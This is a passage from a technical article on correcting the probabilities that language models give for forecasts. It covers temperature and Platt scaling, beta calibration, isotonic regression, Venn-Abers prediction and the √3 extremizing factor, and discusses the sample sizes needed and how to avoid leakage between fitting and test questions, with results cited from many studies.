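| MMLU (exams) | 47.4% | 0.313 | 0.295 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 0.239 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
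| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.2% | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The adaptive method beat the single temperature on all three, but on TruthfulQA, forecasting the same probability every time would have done better than either. With the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, the single temperature had a better Brier score (0.185) than the adaptive method (0.200), which did no better than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

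Much of the gain came from the training objective, which penalizes confidence in wrong answers, rather than from varying the temperature. On MMLU, the average calibration error was 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with the adaptive method. When Xie and colleagues trained the same extra layer with the ordinary log score, the error was 0.226, so the objective accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Its penalty suits an overconfident model but could harm one that is already cautious.

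The comparison also puts the single temperature at a disadvantage, because it had to fit all the words in general-purpose responses. Xie and colleagues note that the words carrying the answer are only a small part of such text. A forecaster who fits a temperature to one-word answers on resolved questions doesn't have this problem.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts one temperature per task. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of each prompt and outputs a temperature, and the average over a task's prompts is the task's temperature. Training the network requires other tasks with known answers, but predicting the temperature for a new task requires only its questions. Shen and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each time training on 56 and testing on the one left out. The results are for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, and lower is better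 in both columns.

| Correction | Average calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own answers | 0.062 | 1.205 |

The last row uses the answers from the test itself, so it shows the limit of improvement and isn't a fair comparison. The borrowed temperature in the second row achieved 91% of the possible improvement in the log score. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, the difference between Thermometer and a borrowed temperature was within the noise. Giving each question its own temperature worked slightly worse than averaging over the task.

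Shen and colleagues also found that Thermometer beat a temperature fitted on the subject's own answers only when fewer than thirty of those answers were available. Forecasters with a few hundred resolved questions have far more than that. The method could still help with a new kind of question that has no outcomes yet, but nobody in either project tested forecasts, and the models they used are now very old.

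### Direct answers in newer models

A single temperature still works on newer models that answer directly, at least on the kind of question used to fit it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude, then used it in all later experiments. That temperature turns a confidence of 95% into 71%. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B make simple visual judgements, such as which of two circles was larger. A single temperature made its confidence well calibrated on 2,000 new trials of each task.

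The right temperature differs between models. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied temperature to saved "Yes" and "No" logits from questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature lowered the calibration error and Brier score of Gemma-31B, but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. As expected, neither model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

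The fitted temperature can also differ between sets of questions for the same model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes fitted temperatures as highly specific to their dataset. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which presents open models for making decisions, fits one temperature per type of question on a separate calibration set. This raised the main benchmark score by 10.0 points for Gemma 4 12B and by 6.7 for Gemma 4 31B, because both were overconfident. For the Qwen models that the project trained itself, many of the fitted temperatures were below 1, which would have made the answers more confident. These temperatures did not always transfer to the benchmark, so the project raised every temperature below 1 to 1. This caution is sensible because the log score can penalize wrongly sharpening a forecast far more than wrongly softening it.

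### Reasoning models

A calibration temperature is often much less useful with reasoning models, because their answer probabilities contain less information about which answers are right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. On visual mathematics problems, the version trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, against 63.6% for the version that answered directly. But the reasoning version's answer probabilities barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.011, against 0.432 for the other version, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

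Welch and colleagues argue that the reasoning has already revealed the answer by the time the model writes it, so the token probability measures only agreement with the reasoning. To test this, they took reasoning that the version that answers directly had produced when asked, hid every mention of the chosen answer, and recomputed the answer's probability. On a set of general-knowledge questions about images, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

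Changing the temperature cannot restore this lost resolution. The experiments used images and fairly small open models, but the explanation should apply equally to a model that reasons about news articles and then writes "Yes".

One way around the problem is to stop the reasoning early. Kumaran and colleagues cut off Gemini Flash 3's reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. These answers were about as accurate as those given after the full reasoning, but their logits still varied enough to help predict which were right. This method requires access to both the reasoning and the logits, which for most people means using an open-weight model. A temperature fitted at the 90% mark would also be wrong for answers given after the full reasoning, because their log-odds are more extreme.

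Asking a model for its confidence before it starts reasoning gives yet another quantity. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the model will solve a problem, which it can estimate beforehand, from the chance that the answer it reached is right. *CALIBER* trains the model to state both and scores each against its own target. Fitting a single temperature to a mixture of the two would not correct either one properly.

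Reasoning interferes less with confidence estimates based on agreement between repeated answers. In Welch and colleagues' comparison, the share of ten answers that matched the most common one ranked right and wrong answers better for the reasoning model on three of four sets of questions. On the visual mathematics problems, the score for this ranking rose from 0.345 to 0.767. The exception was identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning also made the model slightly less accurate.

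But a single temperature may not correct even these shares. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition problems. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question agree, and such answers are right 95% of the time on easy problems and 50% of the time on hard ones. Correcting the 70% share then takes a slope of about 3.5 on the easy problems and 0 on the hard ones.

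## Fitting and testing a correction on resolved questions

The right slope and intercept depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of question, so a forecaster has to estimate them from resolved questions similar to the new ones. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, but it is harder to find enough suitable questions and avoid counting the same evidence several times.

### Choosing the questions

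The model must not have had access to the outcomes of the questions used to fit the correction. Suppose it gives 95% to each of 200 events. It had access to the outcomes of 100 of them, all of which happened, and 85 of the other 100 happened. Because 92.5% of the 200 events happened, the fitted correction would leave the forecasts almost unchanged, although new forecasts of 95% will come true only 85% of the time.

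Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent on old ForecastBench questions and took several precautions to keep later information from it. The forecast dates, October 26 and November 9, 2025, were later than the models' advertised knowledge cutoffs, though Murphy warns that an advertised cutoff doesn't prove that a model has seen nothing later. The agent could also search the web, so Murphy restricted searches by date, had a second model remove results that contained later information, put date limits on the data tools, and blocked websites that might show the outcome. Another model then checked one batch and flagged 1.5% of the search results that the agent had seen. The flagged results appeared in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

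Waiting for questions to resolve also limits which questions can be used to fit a correction. ForecastBench releases about 250 market questions for each forecast date, and only about 100 from each of Murphy's two dates had resolved by April 10, 2026. A correction fitted to those questions is based only on ones that resolved within about five months, and it may not suit questions that take longer.

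Changing the model or prompt means refitting the correction, which requires running the new version on resolved questions. The cost is modest; Murphy spent about $250 to run Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each of 400 questions. But a newer model's training data may include the outcomes of old questions, so resolved questions gradually become unusable and need replacing.

### Fitting the slope and intercept

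Platt scaling chooses the slope and intercept that give the corrected forecasts the lowest average log score, which programmers call the log loss. Suppose a model gives 20% to 100 events, of which 30 happen, and 80% to another 100, of which 65 happen. The correction should turn 20% into 30% and 80% into 65%. In log-odds, this means

slope × (−1.39) + intercept = −0.85

slope × 1.39 + intercept = 0.62

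The solution is a slope of 0.53 and an intercept of −0.11, which would turn a new forecast of 90% into 74%.

When the forecasts take more than two values, a straight line usually can't match every frequency, so the fit is a compromise. In any such fit, the average corrected forecast equals the share of events that happened. Comparing the two is a quick way to check that the software did what the forecaster intended.

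The log score is easier to minimize than the Brier score because it is a convex function of the slope and intercept, so a standard search finds its lowest point. Murphy points out, in a discussion of averaging forecasts, that the Brier score is not convex on the log-odds scale.

The fit can still fail on a small sample. If every event forecast above 60% happened and none forecast below 60% did, a steeper slope always scores better, so no finite slope is best. Adding a penalty proportional to (slope − 1)² prevents this by pulling the slope towards 1, which means no change. Some logistic regression software instead applies a default penalty that pulls the slope towards 0. This moves every forecast towards the base rate, so the settings are worth checking.

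### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

A forecast of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the forecaster has to clip it, or replace it with a small positive probability, before fitting. The chosen limit can matter a lot. With a slope of 0.5 and no intercept, a 0% forecast becomes 3.1% if clipped to 0.1%, but 12.5% if clipped to 2%. The limit should be the same when fitting and when forecasting. For a model that writes whole percentages, 0.5% is a natural choice, since anything smaller rounds to 0%.

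A cap on the final forecast is meant to limit the damage from a confident mistake. For example, raising forecasts of 0.1% to 2% improves the average log score if more than about 0.6% of those events happen, and the average Brier score if more than about 1.05% do. A forecaster with a few hundred resolved questions can't tell whether such events happen 0.1% or 1% of the time, so a cap is a reasonable precaution, especially under the log score.

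A cap that raises very low forecasts to 2% worsens the score when the event doesn't happen. ForecastBench includes questions about whether conflict in some place will rise tenfold, and Murphy gives their base rate as 0.00. On each question where the event doesn't happen, a 2% forecast adds 0.0004 to the Brier score and 0.020 to the log score. A cap can also reduce resolution in a way that a slope and intercept can't, because it changes both 0.1% and 1.5% to 2%.

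Murphy's agent keeps each submitted forecast between 2% and 98%, and uses a range of 5% to 95% when a run ends without submitting one. It applies these limits before the correction, so a slope of 1.3 would turn a 2% forecast into 0.6%. A forecaster who wants a firm limit has to apply it after the correction.

### Keeping related questions together

A fair test of a correction uses questions left out of the fitting, preferably later ones, because forecasters will apply the correction to future questions. If a forecaster fits the correction on questions from January to June and tests it on questions from July to September, the test also shows whether it still works when the news changes.

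Related questions belong together in either the fitting set or the test set. Murphy's 400 questions include only 355 different ones, because some appear on both dates. Many cover the same quantity at several deadlines, which brings the number of outcomes to 791. If a share price jumps after a week and stays high, the 7-day, 30-day and 90-day questions may all resolve "Yes" for the same reason. Putting two of them in the fitting set and the third in the test set partly reveals the test answer during fitting. Splitting ten questions about one election causes the same problem.

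In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a stricter split for their tests on altered French text. They kept each question in the same part of the split as its altered versions and any other questions that shared its passage.

A correction fitted on the same questions used to fine-tune a model does almost nothing, because the model already looks calibrated on those questions, even if it is overconfident on new ones. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*. To avoid it, they fine-tuned a model on 70% of the data and fitted the correction on the other 30%. They then fine-tuned the original model again on all the data and applied the same correction to the new model. This worked well in their experiments, although it assumes that the two fine-tuned models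 are miscalibrated in the same way.

The final comparison should score the corrected and uncorrected forecasts on the same questions. In Murphy's experiments, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between methods for 2.7%, so a correction could easily seem better just because it was scored on easier questions.

### How many questions a fit needs

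Suppose half of a model's forecasts are 30% and half are 70%, the intercept is fixed at zero, and the questions are independent. The standard error of the fitted slope is

1 / √(n × x² × p(1 − p))

where n is the number of questions, x the log-odds of the forecast and p the chance of the event. If the forecasts are already calibrated, x is ±0.847 and p(1 − p) is 0.21. This gives 0.26 for 100 questions and 0.08 for 1,000. The next table adds forecasts closer to 50% and further from it.

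| Forecasts | 100 questions | 300 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If every forecast is either 30% or 70%, 100 questions are too few to reliably distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 1.3, because the difference is little more than one standard error. You need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

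Fitting an intercept as well as a slope doesn't increase the standard error of the slope when the forecasts are balanced around 50%, but increases it a lot when they are all on the same side of 50%. With 100 questions, half forecast at 10% and half at 30%, the standard error is 0.18 if the intercept is fixed and 0.42 if it is estimated too.

These figures are valid only if the questions are independent. If 300 outcomes come from 100 questions with three deadlines each, and the three always resolve the same way, the sample contains only as much information as 100 independent outcomes. Software that treats all 300 as independent would report a standard error of 0.15 when the true one is 0.26.

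Correcting forecasts with a noisy slope estimate can do more harm than good. If the forecasts are moderately miscalibrated, with a true slope of 1.3, a 70% forecast should be 75%, and correcting it perfectly improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0026. If the forecasts are already calibrated, a slope fitted on 100 questions would typically move a 70% forecast up or down by 4.6 points. This worsens the expected score by about 0.0021, almost as much as the perfect correction would improve it. With 1,000 questions, the expected score worsens by only about 0.0002.

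Confirming such a small gain is even harder. When the true slope is 1.3, the standard error of the measured improvement is about 0.0014 even with 1,000 test questions. A test on 100 questions can show that a correction does serious harm, but it is too small to detect a slight improvement.

Estienne and colleagues corrected answer probabilities on five text-classification tasks, using one slope for all answers and a separate intercept for each. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's log score divided by the log score for always stating the base rates. Lower is better, and a ratio above 1 is worse than stating the base rates. Each corrected score is the median over several random samples of labelled examples.

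| Task | Uncorrected | Fitted on few examples | Fitted on many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 answers | 0.32 | 0.43 (32 examples) | 0.20 (512 examples) |
| News topics, 4 answers | 0.78 | 0.38 (32 examples) | 0.36 (512 examples) |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 answers | 2.22 | 0.36 (56 examples) | 0.30 (896 examples) |

On news and encyclopedia topics, where the raw probabilities were poor, fitting the correction on a few dozen examples brought most of the improvement. On film reviews, where the raw probabilities were already fairly good, fitting on 32 examples made them worse, while fitting on 512 made them much better. The best AI forecasters are more like the film review case, since their written forecasts are already good. A forecaster with a hundred resolved questions should therefore expect a correction to fix only a large error.

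### Straight lines, curves and steps

Platt scaling is one of several corrections that people fit to outcomes. These corrections differ in which errors they can repair and how much data they need. The last column of the table is a rule of thumb based on the calculations above, and its numbers would be higher for questions that are related to each other.

| Correction | Numbers fitted | What it can change | Independent questions needed |
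|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | The slope, with 50% fixed | A few hundred |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The slope and the overall level | Several hundred |
| Beta calibration | 3 | High and low forecasts by different amounts | Several hundred, with many at both ends |
| Isotonic regression | One for each step | Any pattern that never decreases | A thousand or more |
| Venn-Abers prediction | Two sets of steps | The same, with a range for each forecast | A thousand or more, but safer with fewer |

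An intercept is often worth fitting. Estienne and colleagues found that temperature scaling did significantly worse than corrections that also included intercepts, both for Llama 3.2 1B and in most cases for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, fitting an intercept with the slope fixed at 1 gave results between the two. They conclude that much of the error came from a mismatch between the probabilities a model gave to answers and how common those answers were. After fine-tuning had removed the mismatch, temperature scaling worked best. An intercept should help in a similar way with yes-or-no forecasting questions if the model leans towards one answer.

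Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, replaces the straight line with a curve:

new log-odds = a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c

If a equals b, the curve is an ordinary logit adjustment with slope a and intercept c. If they differ, it adjusts high and low forecasts differently. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.35, a forecast of 50% stays the same, 95% falls to 86%, and 5% rises only to 7%. A logit adjustment that kept 50% fixed and lowered 95% to 86% would raise 5% to 14%. The extra parameter suits a model that is overconfident that events will happen but not that they won't. Estimating it requires enough questions with high and low forecasts, and few events with low forecasts happen.

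Isotonic regression, the never-decreasing curve from the first section, sorts the questions by forecast and merges neighbours until the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. The result is a staircase. Each step is estimated only from its own questions, so if a step contains 20 questions and the true chance is 70%, its standard error is about 10 percentage points. Slightly different forecasts on the same step also become identical after correction.

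Venn-Abers prediction makes isotonic regression safer by giving a range instead of a single probability. For each new question, it adds the question to the resolved ones and fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the event will happen and once as if it won't. In the first section's example, two events had forecasts of 20% and neither happened, so isotonic regression gives 0%. For a new event at 20%, the two fits give 0% (0 out of 3) and 33% (1 out of 3). The wide range shows that there is little evidence. With 200 such questions instead of two, the range would be 0% to 0.5%.

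To get a single forecast from the lower value p₀ and the upper value p₁, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, use the formula

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

In the example this gives 25%, the same as adding one imaginary event of each kind to the two real ones. The method guarantees that one of the two values is calibrated, although nobody knows in advance which. The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Forecasting questions often aren't exchangeable, because the news and the topics change over time.

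Giovannotti and Gammerman applied the method to the "Yes" and "No" logits of Llama 2 7B, fitting it on about 2,500 BoolQ questions and testing it on about 10,000. The model's calibration error was consistently lower than with temperature scaling. But they didn't test Platt scaling, so some of the advantage may have come from an overall shift, which Platt scaling's intercept could also have provided. The model is also very old.

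Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) more recently compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They applied all four to token-based and written confidences on exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and ambiguous trivia. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corrections greatly reduced the calibration error of the token-based confidences, which were mostly too high. Before correction, the written confidences were far worse calibrated than the token-based ones, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

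Nikas and colleagues mainly studied a way of fine-tuning models to be better calibrated, and they don't name a best method among the four. They checked whether the benefits of fine-tuning remained after fitting a correction to both the original and the altered model. Those benefits did remain, but the benefits of a simpler technique, which adjusts the model's internal state while it runs, remained in only one of seven models. Anyone who claims to have improved a model's probabilities should run the same check, because fitting a slope and intercept to the original model's probabilities might have achieved as much.

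For most forecasters, Platt scaling is a sensible default. A curve is worth trying only if it beats the straight line on later questions.

### A separate intercept for each source

ForecastBench combines questions from nine sources, including prediction markets such as Polymarket and databases of economic statistics. One correction for all of them may be wrong for each, but nine separate corrections would have very little data. Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling is a compromise. The slope and intercept are shared, and each source has its own offset:

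new log-odds = slope × old log-odds + intercept + offset of the source

The fit minimizes the log loss plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets. Murphy's data include ten questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and none of the events happened, so without the penalty the best offset for that source would have been minus infinity.

Suppose the model gave all ten events 10%, the shared slope is 1, the intercept is 0, and the log loss is summed over questions. The best offset is then −0.36, which lowers the forecasts to 7.2%. If the source had 500 such questions and none of the events happened, the offset would be −2.43 and the forecasts would fall to 1.0%. A source with few questions therefore stays close to the shared correction, and its own record has more influence as the number of questions grows. Murphy set the penalty weight to 1 without tuning it, and reports that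 changing it by up to a factor of ten made little difference.

Murphy used the offsets because the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, one of the economic databases. An offset is an odd remedy, because it moves high and low forecasts in the same direction. It can help if nearly all of a source's forecasts are on the same side of 50%, but otherwise the source needs its own slope. In the main system, Murphy forecast the DBnomics questions with a simple statistical method instead of a language model, because the model struggled with seasonal data such as temperatures.

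Murphy reports the gains on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score), so higher is better. Raising the index from 70 to 71 means lowering the average Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. The table shows the preliminary results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

| Correction | Gain with market prices in the prompt | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
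| Hierarchical Platt scaling | 0.98 | 1.80 |

Most of the gain came from the shared slope and intercept. The offsets added only about 0.3 points, and Murphy gives no margin of error for any of these figures. Gains were smaller with market prices, probably because the prices already kept the forecasts reasonable. Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the main results, but the test used 791 related outcomes and could easily have missed a small gain.

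Murphy's way of splitting the data may also make the corrections look better than they are. Murphy corrected each forecast using a fit to every other record, including records of the same question with other deadlines and dates. Murphy warns that the estimates may be optimistic and "do not establish performance on unseen questions". The effect on the shared slope and intercept is probably small, because each question supplies only a small part of the data used to fit them. The offsets are fitted to fewer questions, so related outcomes affect them more, and an advantage of 0.3 points could disappear in a stricter test. Such a test would hold out all records of a question together, as Murphy did when comparing ways to average several forecasts.

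### When the inputs change

Even a well-tested correction will be applied to inputs that differ from those used to fit it. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the subject stay the same, and expect the probabilities to get worse when either changes. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the kind of change matters.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted on unaltered questions still helps when the text is mildly altered. They took French questions from seven tasks and removed apostrophes or accents or added typing errors, at two levels of alteration that changed up to about 10% of the words. They fitted a temperature for each of six models on 840 unaltered questions, then applied it to altered versions of 3,360 others. This improved every model's calibration error, Brier score and log score at both levels. The table shows results for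 two of the models on the more heavily altered text. Its Brier scores sum the squared errors over all answer options, so they are higher than those used elsewhere.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, uncorrected | 6.0% | 0.323 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-14B, corrected | 2.6% | 0.317 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-3-27B, uncorrected | 16.6% | 0.379 | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-27B, corrected | 3.1% | 0.323 | 0.605 |

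The original temperature still worked on the altered text because the errors had barely changed. Temperatures fitted directly on the altered text were close to the original, and the alterations lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Correcting the spelling before applying the original temperature further improved the Brier and log scores for all six models.

An overall score can miss differences within a confidence range. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was 40–50%, it averaged about 46% on both the original and the heavily altered questions, but the model was right 51% of the time on the originals and only 34% of the time on the altered ones. Some of that gap may be chance. If the gap is real, no single temperature could fit both sets, because it would adjust a confidence of 46% the same way in each.

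A change in the source of the data can do more damage to calibration. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, trained a small model to spot anomalies in computer logs and fitted one temperature on data separate from the training and test sets. They then tested the model on logs from HDFS, a system they had left out of both training and fitting. The model was close to calibrated on the familiar systems. On HDFS, it confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and raised only 84 confident false alarms. The fitted temperature removed almost all the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses.

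This can happen when the misses are more extreme than the false alarms. Suppose a judgement counts as confident when its probability is at least 90%, and the temperature is 1.5. A false alarm at 95% falls to 88% and no longer counts as confident. A missed anomaly that the model gave a 1% chance rises only to 4.5%, which leaves more than 95% on "no anomaly", so the miss still counts as confident. A higher temperature would make the misses less extreme too, but it would also weaken correct judgements and leave the probability of every missed anomaly below 50%. An intercept could raise some of those probabilities above 50%, but estimating it would require outcomes from HDFS itself, including enough of the anomalies that the model tends to miss.

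## Correcting probabilities that the model writes out

The strongest commercial models rarely return token probabilities, so forecasters who use them mostly have to correct the percentages that the models write. A slope and intercept can adjust these percentages in the same way, but the right values may be very different. Post-training tends to make token probabilities too extreme, but a popular fixed correction for written forecasts moves those forecasts further from 50%. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater tested that correction on two different systems and got opposite results.

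### From a written percentage to log-odds

For a yes-or-no question, a written probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and the slope and intercept apply to them as they do for any other forecast.

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, describe an easy way to get this wrong. Software for temperature scaling expects logits and applies the softmax function to them. If someone enters written probabilities instead, the software treats p and 1 − p as the logits of "Yes" and "No". At a temperature of 1, the result is

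e^p / (e^p + e^(1 − p)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)))

Since 2p − 1 is between −1 and 1, the result is always between 26.9% and 73.1%. A forecast of 90% becomes 69.0%. The range is narrower with more answers, because the highest possible result with K answers is e/(K − 1 + e). One of the tests by Wang and colleagues had 60 possible answers, so an answer to which the model assigned 100% would have become 4.4%.

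Fitting a temperature partly hides this mistake. On a set of film reviews, the written probabilities were overconfident, which normally requires a temperature above 1. But the extra softmax had flattened them so much that the best temperature was 0.31, which normally indicates underconfidence. Within the faulty procedure, 0.31 does limited harm, turning 90% into 93% and capping every forecast at 96%. Applying the same temperature to the log-odds would turn 90% into 99.9%.

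The remedy is to take the logarithm of each written probability before dividing by the temperature. With two answers, this is a logit adjustment without an intercept. It also works when the written probabilities don't sum to 1. If a model writes 90% for "Yes" and 20% for "No", the log-odds of "Yes" are ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. Mixtral, an old open model, gave probabilities that didn't sum to 1 for about a quarter of the film reviews. A written 0% still has to be clipped to a small positive number before taking the logarithm.

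Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of three models on three kinds of text. The table converts their temperatures to slopes.

| Model | Film reviews (2 answers) | Emotions (6 answers) | Voice commands (60 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The models are long out of date, and none of the tasks is forecasting. Still, Claude 3's probabilities had to be made more extreme on film reviews and less extreme on voice commands, so no single slope would have suited both tasks. On the emotion task, its fitted temperature cut the average calibration error from 7.8% to 3.9% but worsened the log score from 2.11 to 2.30.

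Written probabilities are also coarse. Without more specific instructions, the models mostly wrote multiples of 0.1, and a correction has to give every 0.7 the same corrected value. Asking Claude 3 for two decimals spread out the film-review probabilities. The average calibration error rose slightly, from 1.0% to 1.8%, but the worst error in any confidence range fell from 52.5 to 10.2 percentage points.

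### The slope of √3

A fixed slope is attractive because it doesn't have to be fitted to resolved questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at Bridgewater that multiplies the log-odds of its forecasts by √3, about 1.73, and adds no intercept. They believe that language models hedge, writing perhaps 60% when the true chance is 85%, probably because of training on human feedback.

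Forecasting researchers call this kind of push extremizing, and often write it as

new p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Alur and colleagues prove that this is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. Dividing the top and bottom by p^a gives

new p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^a)

The ratio (1 − p)/p equals e raised to minus the log-odds, so the formula becomes

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × log-odds))

This is a logit adjustment with slope a and no intercept.

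When there are several forecasts, the result depends on whether one averages their probabilities or their log-odds before applying the slope. For forecasts of 50% and 90%, averaging the probabilities gives 70%, which a slope of √3 raises to 81%. Averaging the log-odds gives 75%, which the slope raises to 87%.

### When a push away from 50% pays

Suppose that events to which a model gives probability p happen with frequency q, and a correction changes p to p′. The expected Brier score changes by

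(p′ − q)² − (p − q)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2q)

If the correction raises the forecast, this is negative only when q is above (p + p′)/2. The correction therefore improves the expected score only if the true frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. The log score has a slightly different threshold, shown in the last column.

| Written forecast | After a slope of √3 | Brier score improves if events happen more than | Log score improves if events happen more than |
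|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

Forecasts below 50% mirror these. For example, 30% becomes 18.7%, which helps only if such events happen less than 24.4% of the time.

Alur and colleagues write that corrections of this kind help only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%. The table shows that being on the correct side isn't enough. If events given 70% happen 73% of the time, the model is on the correct side and slightly underconfident, but moving the forecasts to 81% still makes them worse. For forecasts between 55% and 90%, a slope of √3 is an improvement only if the slope that would calibrate them is above roughly 1.25 to 1.35, depending on the forecast.

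A slope this steep is riskiest under the log score, which neither of the two tests below reports. When an event forecast at 95% fails to happen, the correction raises the log score penalty from 3.0 to 5.1.

### What the theorem behind √3 says

Alur and colleagues take the number from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, a theoretical paper on combining forecasts. It considers k experts who each know part of the relevant information and report the expected value of some quantity, such as next year's economic growth. The person combining the reports also knows the prior, which is the expected value before any expert learned anything. The proposed rule is

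combined forecast = prior + d × (average forecast − prior)

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

An example with a coin shows why d should exceed 1. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should report two thirds. If both see heads, the average of their reports is still two thirds, but someone who saw both flips would say three quarters. The average is too close to the prior of one half because averaging doesn't account for the experts having separate evidence.

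The formula gives a factor of 1 for one expert, 1.29 for two and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. With ten experts, the rule guarantees at least 23% of the improvement that someone with all their information could make over the prior, while plain averaging guarantees 18%. The guarantee requires a condition that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, roughly meaning that learning one expert's information makes the others' less valuable.

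This rule moves the average forecast away from the prior, on the scale of the quantity itself, whereas multiplying the log-odds moves it away from 50%. The two corrections go in opposite directions whenever the average is between the prior and 50%. Suppose 20% of events of some kind happen, and ten expert forecasts for one of them average 30%. The experts have found reasons to think this event is more likely than usual. The theorem's rule therefore raises the forecast to 36%, while multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers it to 19%.

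A probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the theorem can apply to events if one uses the theorem's own rule. The theorem doesn't cover the log-odds version. Neyman and Roughgarden mention that other researchers have studied ways of extremizing probabilities, and add "that is not our setting".

Ten runs of one model also differ from ten experts. If all the experts have the same information, the average is already right and any factor above 1 makes it worse. If their information is independent, the best factor in Neyman and Roughgarden's example is the number of experts. Runs of the same model share all their training but may find different articles, so they fall between these cases, probably closer to the first. The theorem also assumes that each expert reports the correct expectation given what they know, so it doesn't support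 the idea that a slope of √3 undoes hedging.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, had already recommended the factor of √3 in log-odds for combining people's forecasts on Metaculus. Sevilla warned that the theorem was "not clearly applicable in this context" but found that the factor performed well on past questions, so the case for it is empirical. Sevilla also suggested, more hesitantly, a version that accounts for how often such questions had resolved positively.

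### A test where √3 helped

The AIA Forecaster runs OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, ten times on each question, and each run does its own news searches. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. Before correction, the average of the ten written probabilities had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
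|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average probability | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Slope on the average log-odds | 0.1085 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Isotonic regression | Not reported | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | Not reported | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

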